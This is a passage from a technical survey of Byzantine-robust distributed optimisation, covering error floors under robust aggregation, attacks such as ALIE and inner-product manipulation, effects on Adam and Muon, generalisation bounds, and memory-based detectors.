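The size of an error may also depend on the gradient. Suppose it never exceeds a fixed fraction of the gradient's length, $\|e_t\|^2 \le m\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2$ with $m$ below 1. The one-step inequality then becomes

$$F(\theta_{t+1}) \le F(\theta_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}(1-m)\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2$$

and the floor disappears. An error of 10 percent has $m = 0.01$, so it reduces the guaranteed progress per step by 1 percent.

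Even very large errors of this kind can do little harm. To save communication, some systems send only the largest entries of the gradient and set the others to zero. Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the entries, and it reached about the same training error as the uncompressed run, but more slowly. They used momentum, which their theory does not cover.

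A stealthy attacker can usually add an error of roughly constant size even as the gradient shrinks. The largest error that escapes detection depends on the spread between honest workers' gradients, and that spread does not vanish at the minimum.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) combines the two kinds of error in the bound $\|e_t\|^2 \le \zeta^2 + \alpha\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2$. It shows that training with robust aggregation satisfies this bound, so existing results about inexact gradients also apply to training with Byzantine workers. For gradient descent on a strongly convex loss (one with curvature at least $\mu$ in every direction), the floor is of order $\zeta^2/(\mu(1-\alpha))$.

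Accelerated methods, which use a form of momentum to converge in fewer steps, are more sensitive to gradient errors. For a loss whose steepest curvature is 10,000 times its flattest, gradient descent converges with a proportional error of almost 100 percent of the gradient's length, up to constant factors. Most earlier analyses of accelerated methods allowed 1 percent or less, and Gaucher and colleagues raise this to 10 percent. Their method also avoids the floor 100 times higher that several earlier analyses gave accelerated methods in this case.

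### Pointing the update uphill

Once the gradient is shorter than $\zeta$, the attacker can choose an error that reverses the direction of the update, so that the step increases the loss. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) used this in an attack they called inner-product manipulation, because it makes the inner product of the update and the true gradient negative. Earlier guarantees for robust aggregation limited only the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. As training converges, the gradient approaches zero, so an aggregate within a fixed distance of it can point in any direction.

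In one example of median aggregation, three honest workers report $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.3$, with a mean of $0.1$. Two Byzantine workers report $-4$ and $-2$. The median of the five values is $-0.1$, which an honest worker sent but which has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

Xie and colleagues prove that attackers controlling 12 of 25 workers can reverse the median's direction on average if every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations of the honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed, attackers can reverse any coordinate smaller than 1.67 standard deviations, because the smallest of the 13 honest values lies that far below the mean on average.

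The experiment trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, and the attack began after training had made some progress. Every Byzantine worker sent the average of the honest gradients multiplied by $-c$.

| Rule (Byzantine workers) | Training failed or stalled | The rule withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median (12 of 25) | $c = 10$, $c = 0.1$, $c = 0$ | $c = -10$ |
| Krum (11 of 25) | small positive $c$, and $c = 1$ | $c = 10$ |

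At $c = 0$ the attackers sent only zeros, and the median stopped making progress. Krum rejected large reversed vectors, so its designers' tests, which used a very long opposite vector, had not revealed the weakness. When noise dominates, small reversed vectors also pass distance checks, for the same reason that ALIE's vectors do.

These experiments used the largest number of attackers that each rule allows, and both rules are applied to each step separately. The results are evidence about the defences of 2019 and do not contradict the descent bound. On the quadratic loss, an attacker who always pushes uphill with the largest allowed error holds the run at distance $\zeta/\mu$ from the minimum, the same distance as a constant error does. Farther from the minimum, the gradient is larger than the error, so the run descends again.

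Xie and colleagues propose calling a rule Byzantine-tolerant only if the expected inner product of its output with the true gradient is never negative. This criterion is poor by itself, since a rule that always outputs zero satisfies it but never updates the model. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) uses a more workable condition, which requires the inner product to be at least a fixed share of the squared gradient norm, minus a constant. Under PL, this again gives an error floor proportional to $1/\mu$.

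### Optimisers that divide by the recent gradient

Developers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent. As Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik note in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), Adam and its variant AdamW have become the standard choice. For each parameter $j$, Adam keeps an EMA $m_j$ of the gradient and an EMA $v_j$ of the squared gradient, and updates

$$\theta_{t+1,j} = \theta_{t,j} - \eta\,\frac{m_{t,j}}{\sqrt{v_{t,j}} + c}$$

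Here $c$ is a small constant for numerical stability, often $10^{-8}$ according to *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026). If a parameter's gradient is the same at every step, the fraction is close to 1 or $-1$, however small the gradient is.

Suppose a parameter's honest gradient is zero and the attack adds $10^{-6}$ to it at every step. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the parameter by $10^{-7}$ per step. Adam with a step size of 0.001 moves it by about 0.00099, nearly ten thousand times as far. Increasing $c$, the constant in Adam's denominator (here $10^{-8}$), would prevent this, but it would also slow the learning of every parameter whose honest gradients are small.

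Noise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In the example with 50 workers, the attack shifts each coordinate of the average by 0.072, and the noise in an honest average has a standard deviation of about 0.141. Adam drifts by about $0.072/\sqrt{0.141^2+0.072^2} \approx 0.45$ of a full step per iteration until the honest gradient counteracts the shift. If the noise in some coordinate is a thousand times smaller, ALIE's shift is a thousand times smaller too. That coordinate would barely move under gradient descent, but under Adam it drifts as fast as the others.

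On the quadratic loss with a constant error, dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ does not change the resting point. The update still stops at $-\zeta/\mu$, where the gradient and the error cancel, but Adam may get there much sooner. With a curvature of 0.0001 and an error of 0.00001, the shift is 0.1. At the step sizes above and without noise, gradient descent needs about 100,000 steps to cover most of that distance, and Adam needs a few hundred. In a short run, gradient descent's slowness limits the shift in flat directions, but Adam largely removes that protection.

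Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ reduces the effect of large errors. The single-coordinate attack on Krum described earlier can send a value of 1,371 where honest values have a standard deviation of 1. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages, this raises $\sqrt{v}$ to about 43, so the spike moves the parameter by about 32 full steps in total instead of 1,371. But $v$ shrinks slowly afterward, so the parameter at first moves at about a fortieth of its normal speed and needs several thousand steps to recover.

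The descent bound extends to this kind of optimiser. If the optimiser scales every coordinate by a factor between $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$, and $\eta$ is at most $1/(L\Lambda)$, the same algebra gives a floor of $(\Lambda/\lambda)\,\zeta^2$ for the average squared gradient. Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, allow for mini-batch noise and obtain a bias term with the square of that ratio. They apply their analysis to AdaGrad and RMSProp, which, like Adam, divide by past gradient sizes. If the bias shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/4}$, their convergence rate is the same as without bias, but the effect of a constant bias never vanishes.

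The constants in these bounds matter a great deal. If gradients have length at most 1 and the optimiser adds $10^{-8}$ to $v$ under the square root, the scaling factors range from 1 to 10,000. For an error of 0.001, the simple extension without noise gives a floor of 0.01. The general theorem of Surendran and colleagues gives a floor of 150, which is useless because the squared gradient length cannot exceed 1.

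Surendran and colleagues prove no theorem for Adam itself, but they trained image models with biased gradients and found that the bias had a relatively small effect under Adam. They suggest that Adam's bias-correction terms may help. Those terms correct the two running averages for starting at zero and fade early in training, so they are unlikely to explain the small effect over a long run.

Adam's theory is less settled even when every worker is honest. *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (2026) proves fast convergence without requiring convexity, but it assumes exact gradients. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) calls rigorous analysis with noisy gradients an open problem even for strongly convex losses. It proves error rates that improve with larger mini-batches and a longer memory for the squared gradients.

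An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient can drift under skewed noise, even when the noise averages to zero. Suppose a parameter's gradient is $+9$ at one step in ten and $-1$ at the others, so that it averages zero. The optimiser would take nine steps one way for every step back. *Simple Convergence Proof of Adam From a Sign-like Descent Perspective* (2025) analyses Adam as a method of roughly this type. Adam's averaging over many past steps weakens the effect, but in principle an attacker could exploit it with errors that average to zero.

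Muon, a newer optimiser, normalises whole weight matrices instead of single parameters. It keeps the directions in which the averaged gradient would change a matrix but makes the changes equally large, so a weak, steady error in a direction where the gradient is otherwise small can again produce a full-sized change. Malinovsky and colleagues prove that Muon with robustly aggregated momentum converges down to an additive error floor. They measure gradients in a norm suited to the matrix geometry, and an error of Euclidean length 1 in a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix can have a norm of 32.

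Their experiments give no sign that this makes Muon fragile in practice. In simulated training of a 38-million-parameter language model on short stories, the tested version of Muon reached a lower loss under attack than either SGD or SGD with fixed-length steps. It also did better than a tuned AdamW baseline on held-out text. However, these results are averages over a fixed set of attacks, so an attack designed for Muon's quiet directions might still succeed.

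## What error remains after robust aggregation?

The bounds above take the gradient error $\zeta$ as given. Under plain averaging a single Byzantine worker can make it as large as it likes, so a server that wants a guarantee has to combine the vectors by another rule. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the measure that most of the theory now uses to grade such rules. They call a rule $A$ $(b,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any set $S$ of $n-b$ of them,

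$$\|A(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{n-b}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average over $S$. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the spread of the vectors in $S$, meaning their mean squared distance from their own average.

Because the inequality must hold for every set $S$, it holds for the set of honest workers, even though the server doesn't know who they are. It puts no condition on the other $b$ vectors, so it covers every attack by up to $b$ workers, whether or not a detector would have flagged it. The error it permits grows with the disagreement between honest workers, which ALIE also exploits.

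### Why κ cannot be zero

Suppose 20 workers each report a single number, and the server has to tolerate 4 Byzantine workers. Sixteen send 0 and four send 1.

If the four are Byzantine, the honest workers agree perfectly. Their spread is zero, so the rule must output exactly 0. But the same twenty numbers could also arise if the four are honest and hold unusual data (the only French novels, say), while four of the workers that sent 0 are Byzantine. The honest average is then $4/16 = 0.25$ and the honest spread is 0.1875. The rule receives the same numbers as before, so it still outputs 0, and its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the spread. Hence $\kappa$ is at least 1/3. The general limit, which Allouah and colleagues prove, is

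$$\kappa \ge \frac{b}{n-2b}$$

Larger batches don't help here, because the disagreement comes from differences in the workers' data rather than from sampling noise. The workers with French novels would send 1 at every step, and an attacker could imitate them by doing the same.

The rule's output is also wrong when nobody attacks. If all twenty workers are honest, their average is 0.2 and the output is still 0. Ruan and colleagues cite the general result that, with no attacker present, the squared error of a robust rule can reach at least $b/(n-b)$ times the spread. Robust aggregation thus moves a run away from its baseline even without an attack, to the disadvantage of whoever holds rare data.

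Common rules do much worse than the limit. The geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) has a proven $\kappa$ of $4\left(1+\frac{b}{n-2b}\right)^2$, or about 7.1 in this example. With one Byzantine worker among thousands, it is still about 4. The coefficients for Krum and the coordinate-wise median also stay well above zero as attackers become rarer, but the trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks toward zero.

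Allouah and colleagues fix this with nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its $n-b$ nearest vectors (itself included) before applying the rule. In the example, every 0 stays at 0, because its 16 nearest numbers are all 0. Every 1 becomes 0.25, the average of four 1s and twelve 0s. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 1 to 0.25, so a poor choice by the rule causes a much smaller error. With mixing, all these rules reach a $\kappa$ of order $b/n$.

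### From disagreement to an error floor

To turn $\kappa$ into a statement about training, we need a limit on how much honest workers disagree. Let $F$ be the average loss of the honest workers. The usual assumption is that the spread of their true gradients is at most

$$G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2$$

Two workers whose gradients are $x-1$ and $x+1$ have different optimal models, and their spread is 1 everywhere, so $G^2=1$ and $B=0$. Two workers whose gradients are $x$ and $3x$ have the same optimum, $x=0$. Their average is $2x$ and their spread is $x^2$, a quarter of the squared average, so $G=0$ and $B^2=1/4$. A fixed $G$ alone could not bound the second pair's spread, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from 0.

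Substituting this into the definition of robustness bounds the squared error of the aggregated gradient by $\kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2\|\nabla F\|^2$. This is the bound on inexact gradients that Gaucher and colleagues use, with $\zeta^2=\kappa G^2$ and $\alpha=\kappa B^2$. With exact local gradients and $\kappa B^2<1$, the descent inequality derived earlier then gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(F(\theta_0)-F^*)}{\eta T(1-\kappa B^2)} + \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

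With 4 Byzantine workers among 20, an ideal $\kappa$ of 1/3 and $G^2=1$, the error floor is 1/3 if $B=0$. It rises to 1 if $B^2=2$ and to 10 if $B^2=2.9$, and the guarantee no longer holds at $B^2=3$.

No cleverer algorithm could avoid this collapse. Gaucher and colleagues restate a theorem from a second 2023 paper by Allouah and others, by which no distributed algorithm can offer a meaningful guarantee once the Byzantine fraction exceeds $1/(2+B^2)$. For $B^2=3$ that is one in five, or exactly 4 workers in 20. Below that fraction, every algorithm faces some set of honest losses on which its final squared gradient is at least

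$$\frac{G^2}{4}\cdot\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)\,b}$$

With $\kappa=b/(n-2b)$, this is exactly a quarter of the floor above, so a better algorithm could reduce the error by at most a factor of four compared with an ideal rule. Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order $(b/n)G^2$ in 2022, but only for a fixed $G$, so it does not show the collapse.

$G$ matters far more than $B$ to a project that can choose its data. If every honest worker draws from one shuffled pool, their true gradients are identical, so $G$, $B$ and this floor are all zero.

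How large $B$ is in practice is less clear, since most papers assume a value. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derive it for least-squares regression. They assume that every worker's inputs are standardised in the same way, so the true losses all have the same curvature and differ only in where their minimum lies. The differences between true gradients are then the same at every $\theta$. Only sampling error makes the disagreement grow with the gradient, and $B^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of fresh examples per step. Workers can therefore satisfy $\kappa B^2<1$ by using larger batches, but an error floor of order $\kappa$ times the mean squared distance between their ideal models remains. This result depends heavily on the standardisation assumption, which rules out pairs like $x$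 and $3x$, whose disagreement no amount of data would remove.

### Mini-batch noise and local momentum

Workers normally send mini-batch gradients, and the noise adds to their spread. For robust SGD without momentum, Ruan and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ to a floor of order

$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

The $\sigma^2$ here can be very large. In the earlier example with a million parameters, honest noise has length 1,000, so $\sigma^2$ is a million. With $\kappa=1/3$, the aggregate can be as far as 577 from the honest average and still satisfy the definition.

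Local momentum removes this part of the floor. Each worker keeps an EMA of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient, so most of the noise cancels before the rule sees the vectors. With $\beta=0.9$ the permitted error falls from 577 to about 132. To bring it down to 10, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.9994. Ruan and colleagues tie $\beta$ to the step size, with $\beta=1-36\eta L$ in the formal proof, so the averages grow longer as the steps shrink and the noise vanishes from the floor in the limit. The rate stays at $1/\sqrt T$, and the floor becomes

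$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

Averaging over time does not reduce $G^2$, because honest workers with different data disagree in the same way at every step. This disagreement also causes the additive floor that Malinovsky and colleagues prove for Muon.

Under the PL condition, Ruan and colleagues bound the excess loss at the last step, not just an average over the run. The bound falls as $1/T$ to the same floors divided by $\mu$, if the step size is constant for the first half of training and then shrinks like $1/t$. This comes closer to the second meaning of "close", a similar loss, but the comparison is with the best loss the honest workers could reach on their own data.

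The notation omits constants that matter at realistic sizes. Without momentum, the proof covers almost any $\kappa B^2$ below 1 if the steps are small enough. With momentum, it requires $\kappa B^2<1/56$. For 4 Byzantine workers among 20, this means $B^2<0.054$, which excludes the harmless pair with gradients $x$ and $3x$. When $B=0$, the proven floor is $56\kappa G^2$ with momentum and $\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)$ without it. By these bounds, momentum helps only if $\sigma^2$ is more than 55 times $G^2$. The constants probably reflect the proof technique more than the algorithm's behaviour, since Ruan and colleagues note that a constant step size relaxes the condition to $\kappa B^2<1/28$.

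### Steering a run towards a different objective

Ruan and colleagues also show that their floors are tight, up to constants, for any analysis that uses only $\kappa$. In their construction, two honest workers have gradients $x+1$ and $x-1$, so the true average gradient is $x$ and the best model is $x=0$. Their spread is 1, so a rule with $\kappa=1/3$ may miss the average by $\sqrt{1/3}\approx0.577$. The constructed rule misses by this amount in the same direction at every step, outputting $x-0.577$.

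But $x-0.577$ is the exact gradient of another function, $x^2/2-0.577x$, so gradient descent converges to that function's minimum at $x=0.577$, and the run shows no sign of failure. At that point, the squared gradient of the true loss is 1/3, exactly $\kappa G^2$.

The remaining error is larger when disagreement grows with $x$. Let the gradients be $2x+1$ and $-1$. The average is still $x$, but the spread is now $(x+1)^2$, which never exceeds $2+2x^2$, so we can take $G^2=B^2=2$. The permitted error grows as the run drifts, and the rule can output $x-0.577(x+1)$. This is the gradient of a flatter objective with its minimum at about 1.37, where the squared true gradient is 1.87, close to the upper bound of 2.

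To show the effect of noise, the construction uses two workers whose gradients are each off by $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random. The signs differ on half of all steps, and on those steps the rule may err by $\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma$, always in the same direction. This gives the updates an average bias of $\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma/2$, even though the noise averages to zero.

These examples contain no Byzantine workers, and nobody would deploy the harmful rule. They show that a better guarantee cannot be derived from $\kappa$ alone, but not that an attacker can push the geometric median as far as its $\kappa$ of 7.1 would allow. The 2023 lower bound is stronger evidence about attacks because it applies to every algorithm, but it is weaker for rules whose $\kappa$ is far above $b/(n-2b)$.

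### What happened in the experiments

Ruan and colleagues applied the worst permitted error at each step of a one-parameter problem with 20 honest workers and $G=1$, setting $\kappa$ to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The final error rose with $B^2$ in each case, and a larger $\kappa$ narrowed the range of $B^2$ at which training worked.

They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units on MNIST, using 17 workers and four kinds of aggregation rule: Krum and its averaged variant, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. The baseline was SGD with momentum that averaged only the honest workers' updates.

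| Data across workers | Images per batch | Byzantine workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 64 | 0 | Momentum made almost no difference, and both versions trailed the yardstick |
| Similar | 1 | 0 | Much worse than the yardstick without momentum, comparable to it with momentum |
| Very different | 1 | 0 or 4 | Momentum helped throughout, but a gap remained |

The first two rows show the two parts of the error floor separately and confirm that robust rules add some error even when every worker is honest. The runs with 4 Byzantine workers used ALIE, reversed gradients and flipped labels as attacks. The ordering was the same for a larger network (ResNet-20) trained on CIFAR-10 for 50,000 steps with batches of 4 images.

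The experiments support the pattern that the theory predicts, but they don't test the predicted size of the gap. Testing that would require measuring $G$ and $B$ along the run and comparing the gap with $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$.

### What acceleration costs

Accelerated methods are more sensitive to gradient errors than gradient descent. For strongly convex losses, the method Gaucher and colleagues propose requires $\kappa B^2$ to stay below about $\sqrt{\mu/L}$. In return, the number of steps it needs grows only with the square root of the condition number $L/\mu$ (the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest).

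The limit on $\kappa B^2$ also limits the number of attackers. In the worst case, $B^2$ is about as large as the condition number. If the condition number is 100, then up to constant factors, gradient descent tolerates one Byzantine worker in 100, while the accelerated method tolerates one in 1,000 but needs only about a tenth as many steps. Earlier analyses of acceleration would have allowed one in 10,000 at best.

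A second method, PIGS, saves rounds by having the server solve most of the problem locally between them, using a small dataset of its own, or one trusted worker's loss, as a rough model of the full loss. The number of rounds depends on how much the two losses differ in curvature. In tests with logistic regression on MNIST, PIGS was about as robust as gradient descent and much faster. The accelerated methods were also faster than gradient descent but tolerated fewer attackers. With 40 honest workers and one Byzantine worker running ALIE, the training loss levelled off above its minimum, as the theory predicts. None of these guarantees extends to deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

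### A good training loss does not settle the test loss

The results so far concern the loss on the honest workers' training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) studies how attackers affect the loss on new data. It compares Byzantine workers with workers that only poison their data, choosing false examples before training starts and then computing honestly. Earlier work had found similar guarantees on training loss for both.

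They use uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss on any example. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do worse on new data than on its training set.

A version of their construction with 15 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, shows the difference. The loss on an example $z$ between $-1$ and 1 is $z\theta$, so the gradient is $z$. Five honest workers hold only 1s and five hold only $-1$s. The server uses SMEA, a rule with optimal guarantees on training loss. In one dimension, SMEA selects the group of ten numbers with the smallest variance and averages them. The attackers all send 2. SMEA then selects the five 2s and the five 1s, whose variance is 0.25 compared with 1 for the honest workers, and outputs 1.5.

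If one honest training example changes from 1 to 0, the attackers notice the slightly different message and switch to a number so large that the rule discards their messages. The rule then outputs almost exactly the honest average, which is close to 0. Two runs whose data differ in one example therefore move apart by about 1.5 step sizes at every step, compared with 0.001 without attackers and with 100 examples per worker.

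Poisoned workers can't send 2, because their gradients come from real examples and stay between $-1$ and 1. They also can't react during training, because they chose their data in advance. The theory of training loss doesn't capture these differences between the two kinds of attacker because it considers only how far the aggregate is from the honest average at each step, and in the worst case both kinds shift the aggregate by comparable amounts.

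For convex losses with $b$ attackers among $n$ workers, Boudou and colleagues prove that poisoning adds a term of order $b/(n-b)$ to the instability. Byzantine attacks add at least order $\sqrt{b/(n-2b)}$ under SMEA when attackers make up at least a third of the workers. Up to constants, with 15 workers, the poisoning and Byzantine terms are 0.5 and 1 for 5 attackers, and 0.9 and 2.6 for 7. The paper does not prove such a lower bound for Byzantine attacks when attackers make up less than a third. In a simulation of this one-parameter problem with 15 workers, one example each and 1 to 7 attackers, Byzantine attacks produced clearly more generalisation error than the worst poisoning at every number of attackers. It remains open whether the gap is more than a constant factor when attackers make up less than a third of the workers.

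Their upper bound holds for any robust rule. After $T$ steps on a convex loss whose gradients have length at most $C$, the instability is at most

$$2\eta C^2T\left(\sqrt\kappa+\frac{1}{(n-b)\,m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of examples per worker. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. With 16 honest workers, 1,000 examples each and $\kappa=1/3$, the terms are 0.58 and 0.00006. The bound also grows with $T$, so it promises very little about a long run.

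The gap between the two kinds of attacker depends on workers reusing a fixed set of training data. Boudou and colleagues cite work by Farhadkhani and others in which honest workers draw fresh examples at every step. In that setting, the two kinds cause comparable loss on new data. A language model trained on most of its text only once is closer to that case.

Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a worker show that its update follows from data it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker could then attack only by poisoning its data, and the server would still need a robust rule to defend against that.

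## Does it matter whether the detector remembers earlier steps?

Most of the aggregation rules and tests described so far evaluate each step separately and keep no record of earlier ones. ALIE exploits this by using a shift that looks ordinary at every step, even though it would stand out if the steps were added together.

If honest noise in one coordinate has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$ and an attacker shifts that coordinate by 0.3 at every step, the shifts add up to 3,000 after 10,000 steps. Honest noise mostly cancels, so its sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. A shift that averages 0.3 standard deviations per step therefore grows to 30 standard deviations in total. A detector that kept the total could flag the attacker after about 180 steps, when the accumulated shift reaches four standard deviations of the summed noise.

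*Byzantines can also Learn from History* tests whether ALIE's damage comes from its shifts accumulating across steps. On CIFAR-10, the shifts at consecutive steps pointed in nearly the same direction. Their cosine similarity (1 means exactly the same direction) averaged 0.94, and 0.995 when workers used momentum with $\beta = 0.9$. The experimenters then reversed the sign of the shift at every other step, leaving its size unchanged, and training with a trimmed mean converged normally.

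### How much drift can any detector miss?

Suppose a detector knows exactly how an honest worker's messages behave. In one coordinate they follow a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, independently at each step. The attacker's messages follow the same distribution shifted by $\delta$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence an observation gives, on average, for telling two distributions apart. For these two it is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the evidence from independent steps adds up:

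$$D = \frac{T\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on every possible test. The probability of flagging the attacker can exceed the probability of flagging an honest worker by at most

$$\sqrt{D/2} = \frac{\delta\sqrt T}{2\sigma}$$

To stay hidden, the attacker must therefore keep $\delta$ on the order of $\sigma/\sqrt T$, which allows a total drift $T\delta$ on the order of $\sigma\sqrt T$. For 10,000 steps and $\sigma = 1$, the shift is about 0.01 per step and the total drift is about 100. At exactly 0.01 per step, the inequality limits the gap between the two probabilities to 0.5, and the actual gap for normal distributions is 0.38.

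An attacker can't do much better than this. At a shift of 0.06, the total lies six standard deviations from the honest mean, and a threshold halfway between them catches the attacker 99.9 percent of the time while flagging about one honest worker in 740. Varying the shift from step to step doesn't help either, because the divergence depends on the sum of the squared shifts, and for a given sum of squares a constant shift produces the largest total shift.

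A detector without memory allows a shift of order $\sigma$ at every step, so the gradient error $\zeta$ stays constant and training hits an error floor. With full memory, the permitted shift and the error floor both shrink as the run gets longer. The same divergence also limits how far the attack can change the distribution over final models. A detector that averages over $W$ steps falls between these extremes. Its average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt W$, and a shift of that size at every step adds up to $\sigma T/\sqrt W$ over a run of $T$ steps.

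| What the detector averages | Shift equal to one standard deviation | Total over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it sees one step | 1 | 10,000 |
| EMA with $\beta=0.9$ (equivalent to 19 steps) | 0.23 | 2,300 |
| EMA with $\beta=0.99$ (199 steps) | 0.071 | 710 |
| EMA with $\beta=0.999$ (1,999 steps) | 0.022 | 220 |
| All 10,000 steps | 0.01 | 100 |

The usual momentum setting of 0.9 still leaves an attacker more than twenty times the drift that full memory would.

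The calculation depends most on the assumption that the detector knows the honest distribution. In a real run, the true gradient changes at every step and the server doesn't know it, so the server has to compare workers with each other. It also doesn't know which direction the attacker has chosen. In the earlier example with a million parameters, honest noise adds up to a vector about 100,000 long after 10,000 steps. A server that flags totals twice that long would miss a shift of length 17 per step, over a thousand times the 0.01 that would escape a detector that knows the direction. But ALIE's shift in that example had length 300, so the total would reach twice the length expected from honest noise by then after about 33 steps.

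### Two worlds that a forgetful server cannot tell apart

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that memory is necessary for converging to the optimum. They consider algorithms whose result doesn't change when the workers' messages are shuffled within each step. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan have this property when workers send plain gradients. For every such algorithm, there is a problem with a strongly convex loss of curvature $\mu$ and a Byzantine fraction $\gamma$ on which the excess loss stays at order $\gamma\sigma^2/\mu$, however long the algorithm runs.

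Their proof constructs two situations that produce the same messages. Suppose 1,000 workers train a single parameter $x$. In the first situation, all the workers are honest, and at each step each one sends $x-5$ with 4 percent probability and $x$ otherwise. The average gradient is $x-0.2$, so the best model is $x=0.2$.

In the second world, 760 honest workers always send $x$, and the best model is $x=0$. The other 240 are Byzantine. At each step about 40 of them send $x-5$ and the rest send $x$, with the number varying as it would by chance in the first world. In both worlds the server receives about 40 copies of $x-5$ and 960 of $x$, so if it ignores who sent what, it has to give the same answer in both. The best compromise is $x=0.1$, which has an excess loss of 0.005 in each world. With a curvature of 0.01 instead of 1, the best compromise has an excess loss of 0.5.

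A detector can tell the two worlds apart by tracking how many of the unusual values each worker sends. Over 10,000 steps in the first world, each worker sends about 400. In the second, the honest workers send none and each Byzantine worker sends about 1,670.

According to the abstract, time-coupled attacks make methods without memory diverge, but the theorem proves an error floor, which grows without limit only as the curvature approaches zero. The theorem also requires enough attackers to imitate random variation at every step, which means at least 41 attackers for a run of 10,000 steps. It doesn't formally cover 12 attackers among 50, although they could try the same attack.

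### Momentum as a memory

Karimireddy and colleagues use local momentum, which removes the noise part of the error floor. In their proof, the averaging window grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$. It can't cover the whole run because the parameters move and old gradients go out of date. In a run of 10,000 steps, averaging over about 100 of them leaves room for a shift of $0.1\sigma$. Its square is $0.01\sigma^2$, or $\sigma^2/\sqrt T$, and the bound on the average squared gradient also falls as $1/\sqrt T$. A corrected form of momentum, which compensates for old gradients, improves this rate to $T^{-2/3}$.

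Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a new rule called centred clipping. The server starts from the previous step's aggregate $v$ and shortens any message that lies farther than a radius $r$ from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{r}{\|x_i-v\|}\right)$$

No worker can move the result by more than $r/n$, and the rule takes about as much computation as an average. It also keeps rare data that a median would discard. In one test without attackers, each MNIST digit class was half as common as the one before, and workers used one image per batch. Krum and the median rules learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75 percent of the data. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

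The guarantee for centred clipping is numerically weak. It holds only when the fraction $\gamma$ of Byzantine workers is at most 10 percent, and it allows a squared error of $4{,}000\,\gamma$ times the mean squared distance between two honest vectors. At the 10 percent limit, that factor is 400. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these constants.

The experiments went well beyond the proven range. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which 5 were Byzantine, or 11 in the runs with inner-product manipulation. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under ALIE. Momentum generally improved all of them, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

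### Keeping a total for every worker

A server can also do the adding up itself. ByzantineSGD, the algorithm in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, keeps two totals for each worker $i$, where $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient it sends at step $t$ and $\theta_1$ is the starting point:

$$B_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}, \qquad A_i = \sum_t \langle g_{i,t},\, \theta_t-\theta_1\rangle$$

If either of a worker's totals is too far from the median over all workers, the server permanently removes that worker. It also removes any worker whose latest gradient is far from most of the others.

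The second total is there because errors can cancel in the first and still do harm. A worker might push right whenever the model is to the right of its starting point and left whenever it is to the left. For a convex loss with its minimum at $\theta^*$, an error $e_t$ in a worker's gradient contributes $\langle e_t, \theta_t-\theta^*\rangle$ to the convergence bound. The server doesn't know $\theta^*$, but

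$$\langle e_t, \theta_t-\theta^*\rangle = \langle e_t, \theta_t-\theta_1\rangle + \langle e_t, \theta_1-\theta^*\rangle$$

The first part sums over the run to the error in $A_i$, and the second sums to the inner product of the error in $B_i$ with a fixed vector. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are both close to their honest values, the accumulated harm must be small.

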